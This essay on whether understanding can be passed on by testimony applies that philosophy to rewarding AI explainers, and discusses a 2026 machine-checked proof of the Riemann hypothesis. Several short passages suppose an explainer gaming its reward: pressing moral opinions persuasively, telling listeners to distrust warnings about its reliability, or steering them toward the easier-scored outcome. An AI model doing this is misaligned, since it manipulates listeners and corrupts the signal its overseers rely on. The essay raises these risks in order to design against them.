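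Bloomfield would put some of this work on the listener. He writes about safety cases, the documents engineers use to argue that something like a railway signalling system is safe enough to use. AI can now produce them faster than anyone can absorb them. He proposes that the people responsible for a decision each set out what they understand, so that others can challenge it, and record why that understanding is good enough for the decision and how it stays open to revision. Someone who has only skimmed a fluent summary would find this hard, though she could avoid the difficulty by having an AI write her statement.

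For the gas law, a specific warning about where it fails nearly settles the dispute. Elgin can keep her useful falsehood, and the listener needn't believe anything false, as a defender of factivity requires. Such a warning works less well for AI systems, because the explainer often doesn't know where the simplification fails. LIME's formula holds for applications similar to the real one, but a feature that counts for little or nothing in the formula could matter if it changed a lot, and nobody may know how large the change would have to be.

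A warning about where an explanation holds also can't correct a false claim about the cause. An explainer could truthfully say that the springs predict the pressure to within 1% in any container of 20 litres or more, and the listener would still be wrong about why the gas pushes back. The woman the bank refused could hear that the advice about her debt holds only for applicants very much like her, and still not learn that the system had counted her sex against her.

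## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

The woman the bank refused can't inspect its system, so she has to take the explainer's word about the refusal. Philosophers call this testimony, and people learn much of what they know from it. It plainly works for simple facts. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that the next train leaves at 4:15 knows when it leaves. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony also works for understanding. If it does, an explainer may only have to find the right sentence; otherwise, the listener has to work some of it out herself.

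### A corkscrew in pieces

Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thought that people cannot pass on understanding the way they pass on knowledge. A schoolboy can know on good authority that certain lines prove a theorem and still not see how the lines fit together. Burnyeat wrote that seeing this is "something one can only do for oneself". Zagzebski agrees, and thinks that a good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student comes to understand. Hills argues that understanding takes abilities, and that hardly anyone learns abilities such as swimming or riding a bicycle from a textbook.

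Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, uses the example of giving someone a corkscrew. Burnyeat and others think that passing on knowledge is like handing over the whole corkscrew, while passing on understanding is like handing over parts that the listener has to put together. Grimm replies that both need some assembly, which is often quick. Someone who asks a friend why he is late and hears "traffic" understands at once, because she already knows that traffic delays journeys. Even if she understands very little, Grimm counts it as understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. Telling can also fail to pass on knowledge, since few people who have never studied linguistics would learn anything from the sentence "phonemes can take variant allophones". Whether knowledge and understanding pass easily or hardly at all depends on how prepared the listener is.

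According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Boyd makes a related point about Burnyeat's argument. Nobody can see a connection on another person's behalf, but the same is true of believing, and people still pass beliefs to one another.

Hills's argument from abilities is harder to answer. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, replies that the abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it. For example, people can predict what a climate policy will do *because* they understand why the climate is changing. He also denies that abilities always take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test a steak by touching thumb and index finger together and pressing the muscle below the thumb, which then feels like rare meat. The muscle gets firmer as more fingers touch the thumb, and with all four it feels like well-done meat. Anyone who reads this can test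 a steak without practice. But this works only because the reader can already press things and compare how they feel, so the example supports Grimm's point about readiness more than it refutes Hills.

Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, asks how a listener still depends on the speaker after being told something. In one of her examples, a theatregoer sits behind a pillar, and the woman next to him whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. The theatregoer now knows this, but only because his neighbour saw it and is reliable. In another, Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that a dead woman had travelled from Cardiff, and then explains how he knows. Her coat is damp, it hasn't rained in London, and Cardiff is the only place near enough that had both heavy rain and strong wind. Watson would never have worked this out, so most of the credit belongs to Holmes.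 But Malfatti says that once Watson has the reasons, he no longer relies on Holmes in the way the theatregoer relies on his neighbour. She argues that people can depend on others for understanding in all the ways they depend on them for knowledge.

### Saying it well or making the listener work

On Grimm's view, a good explainer finds out what the listener already knows and supplies what is missing. In the house fire case, the mother needs to hear only "faulty wiring", but her son first needs to hear what an electric current can do to a bad connection. On Hills's view, the explainer should also give the boy something to practise on, for example by asking which other things in the house could start a fire.

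Lawler's *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements* adopts the philosopher Bradford Skow's idea of how to recognise what is missing. Suppose someone hears that a rock hit the ground at 4.4 metres per second because it fell from a height of one metre. She can still ask what the height has to do with it. Lawler thinks a person who understands why something happened can answer that kind of question, while a person who merely knows why may not be able to. Lawler adds that people can learn at least some of these answers by being told them. So an explainer could often answer the question before the listener asks it, without making her work it out.

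Hazlett thinks those who deny that one person can pass understanding to another have too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker asserts something and a hearer believes it. People who explain things also draw comparisons, take questions and argue back. An AI system can do all this for as long as the listener likes, so it has little reason to only assert answers.

Having so much information at hand makes it very easy to accept an answer without understanding it. Michael Lynch, one of the philosophers Grimm argues against, subtitled his 2016 book on the internet *Knowing More and Understanding Less in the Age of Big Data*. Hazlett worries that people with so much information overestimate how much they can follow of what experts say. If believing a correct explanation were enough for understanding, a reliable program that printed pages of impenetrable physics would give understanding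 to everyone who trusted it. That is hard to accept, and Grimm doesn't have to, because such readers wouldn't be ready for those pages.

An examiner can begin training before this dispute is settled. If the reward depends on listeners' answers to new questions, and the listeners differ in what they know, training can show which of them need only a sentence and which need practice. A fixed rule against giving answers, like the one in some tutoring systems, assumes Hills is right and wastes the time of listeners who were ready to hear the answer.

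### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Sliwa discusses this case. Many people find it odd, although nobody would object if Eleanor had asked about a train. Hills (2013) considers several explanations in *Moral Testimony*. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or testimony can't pass it on. Perhaps Eleanor should try to gain moral understanding and use that instead, or perhaps relying on other people is bad for her character.

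Hills stresses understanding. In her example, someone who understood why eating meat was wrong could also say whether eating fish was wrong, and whether eating meat would still be wrong without factory farms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Laura Callahan thinks moral understanding also involves emotional responses, which are no easier to pass on than skills.

A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that Eleanor gets at best knowledge from her friend, but argues that it doesn't follow that she would do better to ignore a reliable friend, since that wouldn't give her understanding either. This seems right, and she can also ask for the friend's reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding.

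Even knowing the reasons may not be enough for understanding. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw 2024) describes a hedge fund manager who can explain perfectly well why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price, but who concludes that he should do it because he thinks he should do whatever makes the most money. Dishaw holds that he lacks a basic kind of moral understanding, which is seeing how the wrongness of an action bears on what to do. In another of Dishaw's cases, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region weighs the wrong of lying to her parents against the worry that the truth would cause them, and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision, but she clearly understands a good deal about her choice.

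An examiner who marked only listeners' moral verdicts would give Anna nothing and, if eating meat is wrong, give Eleanor full marks. An explainer trained on those marks would score best by stating the examiner's moral opinions as convincingly as possible. If the examiner also asked what counts for and against an action, Anna would earn marks too. The examiner would still have to decide which considerations count, but people who disagree about the verdict can often agree that a lie and a parent's worry both matter.

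### Right by luck

Testimony is sometimes true only by accident. Kvanvig imagines someone who reads an accurate history of how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. The other books within reach are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Many philosophers would say that she therefore doesn't know what she has read. Kvanvig thinks she still understands it, because understanding depends on how she fits true information together, not on how she got it. In a later case of his, the book itself is wrong, but the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He accepts that this reader can understand the subject too.

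Pritchard accepts only part of this. Suppose many people have plausible but mistaken stories about why a house burned down, and the owner happens to ask the one person who knows. Pritchard says the owner then understands why it burned down, but doesn't know why, because she was too lucky in whom she asked. If someone instead invents a story to deceive her and it turns out to be true, Pritchard says she neither knows nor understands. Lawler explains the difference with an archer. When a gust of wind carries a stray arrow into the bull's eye, luck has come between the archer's skill and his success, so hitting the target is not his achievement.

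Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck rules out understanding exactly when it rules out knowledge. If a negligent author makes up claims about the Comanche that all happen to be true, a reader may fit them together well and still not understand the real Comanche. Grimm treats the lucky choice of a reliable book among bad ones differently. He borrows a case in which six children each pick one of six books, only one of which gives the right capital of Austria. Asked which child knows the capital, people tend to choose the one with the correct book. They would be more reluctant to say that this child knew or understood what he read there if he had already believed twenty books of lies on other subjects. Khalifa also denies that people can come to understand the world by sheer luck.

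| Where the true explanation came from | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source among reliable ones | Can give understanding | Can give understanding | Can give understanding |
| A reliable source among bad ones | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge | Sometimes both, sometimes neither |
| A bad source that happened to be right | Understanding without knowledge | Neither | Neither |

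Researchers have also asked ordinary people about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, two studies from 2018 and 2019 gave mixed support to the idea that people think understanding is compatible with luck.

An examiner who tests only the listener can't distinguish a careful history from an invention that happens to be true, because readers of either give the same answers. But an explainer that guesses among five equally likely causes will be right for about one listener in five and mislead the rest, so its average score over many conversations will be low. Since training works on average scores, the reward needn't depend on where each true explanation came from, as long as the examiner knows the right answers and asks about enough different cases.

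Grimm also doubts that readers can get understanding from an author who doesn't have it. That would matter for AI, because people disagree about whether language models understand anything. But the authors in his examples were careless and right only by luck. An explainer whose claims are reliably true doesn't have that fault, whether or not it understands them.

Average scores don't show whether a listener is gullible. Someone who believes whatever a fluent explainer tells her will score well when the explainer is accurate, but she may believe a conspiracy theorist the next day. To find out how she came to her view, the examiner has to give her a reason to doubt the explainer.

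### Taking the trust away

In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén gives the example of Bernie, a retired mechanic whose local newspaper has warned him not to believe anything a visiting con man says. The con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house, and the con man accurately describes how it behaved just before it stopped. Bernie sees at once that the timing belt must have broken. He has no good reason to believe the description, but Dellsén thinks he understands what is wrong with the car. The con man's dishonesty played no part in the breakdown, so knowing about it doesn't weaken Bernie's grasp of how a broken belt stops a car. Hills says much the same about the student who keeps her view of Napoleon when her teacher contradicts it.

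Dellsén thinks people can understand something without believing it. A physicist might use string theory expertly to explain things while doubting that it is true. If the theory is true, he says, she understands the world's basic structure as well as a colleague who believes it. She only has to accept the theory, meaning that she treats it as given when she explains things.

These cases suggest a test of whether a listener has understood an explanation or only trusted it. The examiner tells her afterwards that the explainer is unreliable, then asks her again. She should now doubt anything she believed only on trust, but still have any reasons she can see for herself.

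Suppose an explainer claims that the first few odd numbers always add up to a square, as 1 + 3 + 5 makes 9. One listener takes its word for this. Another hears that she can start with one square tile, put three more around two of its sides to make a two-by-two square, then five more to make a three-by-three square, and that each new layer takes two more tiles than the last. The examiner then says that the explainer gets half its mathematics wrong. The share of the added confidence that survives is

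(confidence after the warning − confidence at the start) / (confidence after the explanation − confidence at the start)

| Listener | At the start | After the explanation | After the warning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the explainer's word | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 10% |
| Has seen how the tiles fit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 90% |

Before the warning, the squared-error score rewards both explanations equally. The warning distinguishes an explainer that firmly asserts a truth from one that shows why it is true. No list of true claims could make that distinction.

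But a reasonable listener might lose confidence in the reasons as well. A clever deceiver can make a bad argument look good, so someone who learns she has been listening to one should wonder whether she missed a flaw. The examiner can allow for this by giving her time to check. She can lay out the next layer of tiles and count them, and her confidence should recover, whereas the listener who took the explainer's word has nothing to check.

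In most subjects, unlike with the tiles, someone can follow an explanation and still depend on the explainer's word for some of the facts. The engine's owner may see why a stuck thermostat makes an engine overheat, but if she has only the explainer's word that hers is stuck, she should become less sure of it when she has reason to doubt the explainer. Watson may likewise have only Holmes's word for the weather in Cardiff. If he found out that Holmes invents weather reports, he could still follow the reasoning but would have to give up the conclusion. *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* (Park 2018) objects that Dellsén's view leads to odd statements, and that we can't infer anything about the world from what we understand if we needn't believe it. It would certainly be strange for the owner to say that she understands why her thermostat is stuck but doesn't believe that it is.

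An examiner could avoid this difficulty by asking the owner to suppose that the explainer was right about the parts, and then say what would follow. This is close to what Dellsén means by acceptance. However, the boy in the house fire case can also suppose that the fire chief was right, and repeat "faulty wiring". The examiner would therefore have to ask questions that are new to the listener, and the warning would then add little to an ordinary transfer test. So the warning is most useful when the explainer could have given the listener a check to do alone, such as testing the thermostat in a pan of hot water.

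Rewarding confidence that survives a warning risks rewarding stubbornness too. An explainer could make its listeners stubborn by telling them that jealous rivals will call it unreliable and that they shouldn't listen. Explanations can also make people stubborn when nobody intends it. In 1980 the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories suggesting that firefighters who like taking risks are better at their job, or worse at it. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the cases. Many people still believed in the connection, especially if they had written an explanation of it. They would have passed the test with the warning, even though the evidence for their belief was invented.

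Dellsén distinguishes evidence that takes away a listener's reason for trusting a source from evidence that the claim itself is false. The newspaper's warning about the con man is the first kind. If the newspaper had instead reported that the car had just had a new timing belt, Bernie would have had a reason to think his diagnosis was wrong. An examiner needs to try both kinds. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A listener who has checked the first ten cases has some reason of her own to think it always does, so a warning about the explainer needn't lower her confidence much. But for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If she sees this and is still 90% sure that the formula always gives a prime, she has become stubborn, and her squared penalty is 0.81.

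Such a test only works if some of the explanations are false, so the examiner doesn't have to lie. Each person could talk to one of several explainers, some of them actually unreliable, and hear afterwards how often theirs was wrong. The explainer shouldn't know whether a conversation will end with a warning or a counterexample, or it could prepare the listener for it.

One of the experiments with conspiracy theories comes fairly close to the test with the warning. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its effect. But participants learned about the AI's purpose, not its accuracy, and they learned this before the conversation. In a closer test, researchers would wait until participants' belief had fallen, tell them that the AI often gets its facts wrong, and measure how much of the belief came back.

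Some of it probably should come back, since few participants could have checked the evidence themselves. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe is in the same position. She may perfectly follow the explainer's account of how researchers compare vaccinated people with others, but she can't repeat a trial with thirty thousand people. If she then hears that the explainer invents its figures, she ought to doubt what it told her about the vaccine. A reward that penalised the explainer for her doubts would penalise it for something no explanation could have changed.

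## When true belief is enough

The woman who asked about the vaccine may not mind having to trust the explainer. She wanted to know whether to have the injection, and a true belief is enough to decide that. But Duncan Pritchard thinks "we would surely rather understand than merely know", and many philosophers agree with him. If they are right, an explainer that leaves people with only true beliefs gives them less than they would like.

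### What understanding is worth

Understanding is not always worth more than knowledge. Grimm points out that understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another hardly seems better than knowing that God exists, if that is true. It is fairer to compare understanding and knowledge of the same matter, such as understanding why a house burned down and just knowing that faulty wiring caused it.

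Pritchard argues that understanding is worth more because it is an achievement. If a visitor to Chicago asks a local where the Sears Tower is, she learns the answer, but the local deserves most of the credit. Understanding, Pritchard thinks, always takes significant ability or effort of one's own, and achievements are worth having for their own sake. Grimm replies that when a homeowner understands a fire because the fire chief explained it, the chief deserves the credit for the explanation being true. If the chief had wrongly blamed a cigarette, she would have believed that just as readily. She can take credit for seeing how the explanation fits together, but sometimes a good teacher deserves most of that credit too. Understanding can also be effortless. Anyone who sees a knee hit an inkwell understands why the ink spilled, while a detective may work for months just to learn who committed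 a murder. If achievement were the goal, an explainer would have a reason to make its listeners struggle for an answer it could give in one sentence.

Grimm discusses another argument, from Jonathan Kvanvig, that understanding brings inquiry to a proper end because it satisfies people's desire to make sense of things. But an astrologer who has made sense of his life by the stars may feel equally satisfied, even though he ought to keep looking. Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding has the advantage of being transparent, meaning that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. But people have long been confident in mistaken explanations, which counts against this view too. Grimm's compromise is that people can tell by reflection how their model of the world fits together, but not whether it is accurate. This is still useful because they can then give their reasons to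 other people, who may find the mistake.

Grimm suggests that understanding reflects the world more deeply than a stock of true sentences. He borrows a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts every premise of an argument, and even accepts that the conclusion follows, but never sees that it does. Grimm admits that the practical value of understanding is less open to doubt, since people who grasp how things depend on one another can predict and control them. This seems the best of the arguments for understanding, but it applies only to someone who will have something to predict or control.

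Nobody can understand more than a small part of what they rely on. A town can manage with a few people who understand engines, as long as everyone else can find them. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that a paper on the lifetime of certain subatomic particles had 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Edward Craig thinks this dependence explains why people talk about knowledge at all, since they say that someone "knows" to recommend a good source of information. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, proposes that people say someone "understands" to pick out a good explainer. He thinks we can work out what understanding is by asking what a good explainer needs, even if people explain well because they understand. He concludes that understanding is valuable but that knowledge plays the more important roles in our lives.

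It is harder to manage when there is a reliable source of information but nobody who can explain. Mathematicians were in roughly this position in November 2026.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function that begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same total. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated introduction written by Claude Fable 5.2, explains why in a few lines. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying them gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. The function therefore contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary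 part, and ask where it equals zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part of exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and came without a paper for people to read. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written version ran to about 60,000 pages; Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, but later called that figure a joke.

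A day later, Lean's users certified the proof as correct, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. None of this required anyone to follow the argument or trust Alpöge or Claude. A mathematician who heard afterwards that Claude often makes mistakes would have no reason to lose confidence in the result, so she could pass the test with the warning even if she didn't understand the proof.

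On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another proof of the hypothesis appeared, 940 pages long and written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof, but they could rely only on the one Alpöge had announced, which they could not read.

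For some purposes the second is all anyone needs. Over the years, mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it is, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is never wrong by more than

√x × ln x / 8π

once x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this limits the error to about 1.1 million in a total of 37.6 billion primes. Schoenfeld's limit now holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them, and a person can use it without knowing anything about the proof. Alpöge's proof also covers a more general hypothesis, which guarantees that a test for prime numbers devised by Gary Miller always works. A programmer who wants to use Miller's test only needs to know that the hypothesis is true.

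### What mathematicians still want

The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected on the day of the announcement that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It also doubted that anyone could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the checks resolved this the next day. They did not resolve its other complaint, that the hypothesis had been valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof did not advance understanding in the same way.

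William Thurston had made the general point in 1994, in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a very long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed came from people's desire to understand a proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

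Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. As a young man he quickly proved several major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but wrote them up in a way few people could follow. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field, and some advised students not to enter it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his ways of thinking, and the subject grew. So true theorems can discourage research if nobody else learns how to think about them.

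The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, takes a similar view. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It added that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the institute had not decided whether to award the money.

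Work on explaining the proof began at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" meant for people, which has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the shortest version.

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and also summarises it in three steps:

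1. Certain weighted sums over the primes never rise far above their expected values throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in those sums that the first step rules out.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically around ½, so a zero on the left would need a partner on the right. There are none on the right, so they all lie on the line.

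Someone who follows this outline can already explain why ruling out zeros on one side was enough. But nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Michael Rubinstein describes a 265-page draft guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind, and the bound from thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, which also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of either can see how the parts fit together, but they still have to rely on the computer's checks for the hardest part.

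An earlier AI result shows what people can do once they follow an argument. OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above a certain limit below 1. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) replaces one of the main ingredients of that proof, sums based on cube roots of 1, with similar sums based on fourth roots of 1. The new proof rules out zeros with real part above 599/600 and is meant to be shorter and easier to read. Someone who knew only that OpenAI's theorem was true couldn't have known which part to replace.

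An AI system could also make changes like this. The better these systems get at finding new theorems, the less mathematicians will need to understand earlier ones to make progress. That weakens the practical argument for understanding, but it wouldn't satisfy Thurston, who equated mathematical progress with human understanding.

### When a listener needs more than the answer

Most people who ask an AI system for an explanation aren't trying to advance mathematics. Having only a true belief is a disadvantage for them if they will face new cases it doesn't cover. Some beliefs cover much more than others. "The thermostat is stuck" is about one engine on one day, while the Riemann hypothesis applies to infinitely many numbers. But someone who knows only that the hypothesis is true still can't tell whether the method of proving it would work for a different function.

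People who have a true belief without understanding can also lose out when circumstances change. Suppose an explainer tells a driver that she can cool her overheating engine by turning on the heater. This works while the coolant pump does, because hot coolant flows through the heater and loses heat to the air in the car. If the pump breaks, the coolant barely moves and the heater hardly helps. A driver who understands why the advice worked will stop the car, but one who only remembers the advice may keep going.

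More reliable explainers make understanding less useful to their listeners, at least where mistakes do little harm. Suppose that asking the explainer a question about the car takes a minute, and that learning enough to answer such questions correctly without help takes half an hour. If the explainer is always right, learning saves time only after thirty questions. If it is wrong once in fifty times, and each mistake means an hour at a garage, asking takes the driver 2.2 minutes on average and learning saves time by the fourteenth question. If it is wrong once in a thousand times, learning doesn't save time until the twenty-ninth. The calculation changes if a mistake could kill someone, if the driver can't tell how often the explainer is wrong, or if something else catches the mistakes, as Lean does for proofs.

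Where none of this applies, insisting on understanding wastes the listener's time. A traveller who asks when the next train leaves doesn't want to learn how railways draw up timetables. A homeowner filling in an insurance form needs only the cause of the fire. A driver whose engine is steaming should be told not to open the radiator cap, and any discussion of pressure can wait.

### Whose choice it is

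An explainer is being paternalistic if it withholds a plain answer for the listener's own good when she has asked for it and could use it safely. A tutor that gives only hints may be reasonable in a school, where students have come to learn, but a driver stranded beside the motorway would find it insufferable.

An alternative is to let the listener decide. She usually knows better than the explainer how much time she has and whether she wants to learn about coolant. But people have to choose before they know what they will be missing, and they often misjudge it. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. People's wishes also conflict. A student who enrolled to learn algebra may just want the answer at midnight. The explainer can reasonably remind her why she enrolled and offer a hint first. If she still wants the answer, it should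 probably give it, unless she has asked it beforehand not to.

A person's wish to be given only the conclusion matters less when other people depend on her understanding. An engineer who approves a railway signalling system can't excuse herself by saying that the conclusion was all she wanted. By contrast, a patient who agrees to an operation can leave the surgical technique to the surgeon, though she needs to understand the main risks because the decision is hers.

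Letting the listener choose also creates a problem for training. Suppose developers reward the explainer for true belief when the listener wants an answer and for understanding when she wants to learn. If the first reward is easier to earn, training will favour an explainer that steers her towards the answer, for example by starting with "Shall I just tell you?" The examiner could record her choice before the conversation starts, but then she couldn't change it if she became curious partway through. Developers could instead compare each score with the average for listeners who made the same choice. The explainer would then gain little by talking her out of learning, and she could still change her mind.
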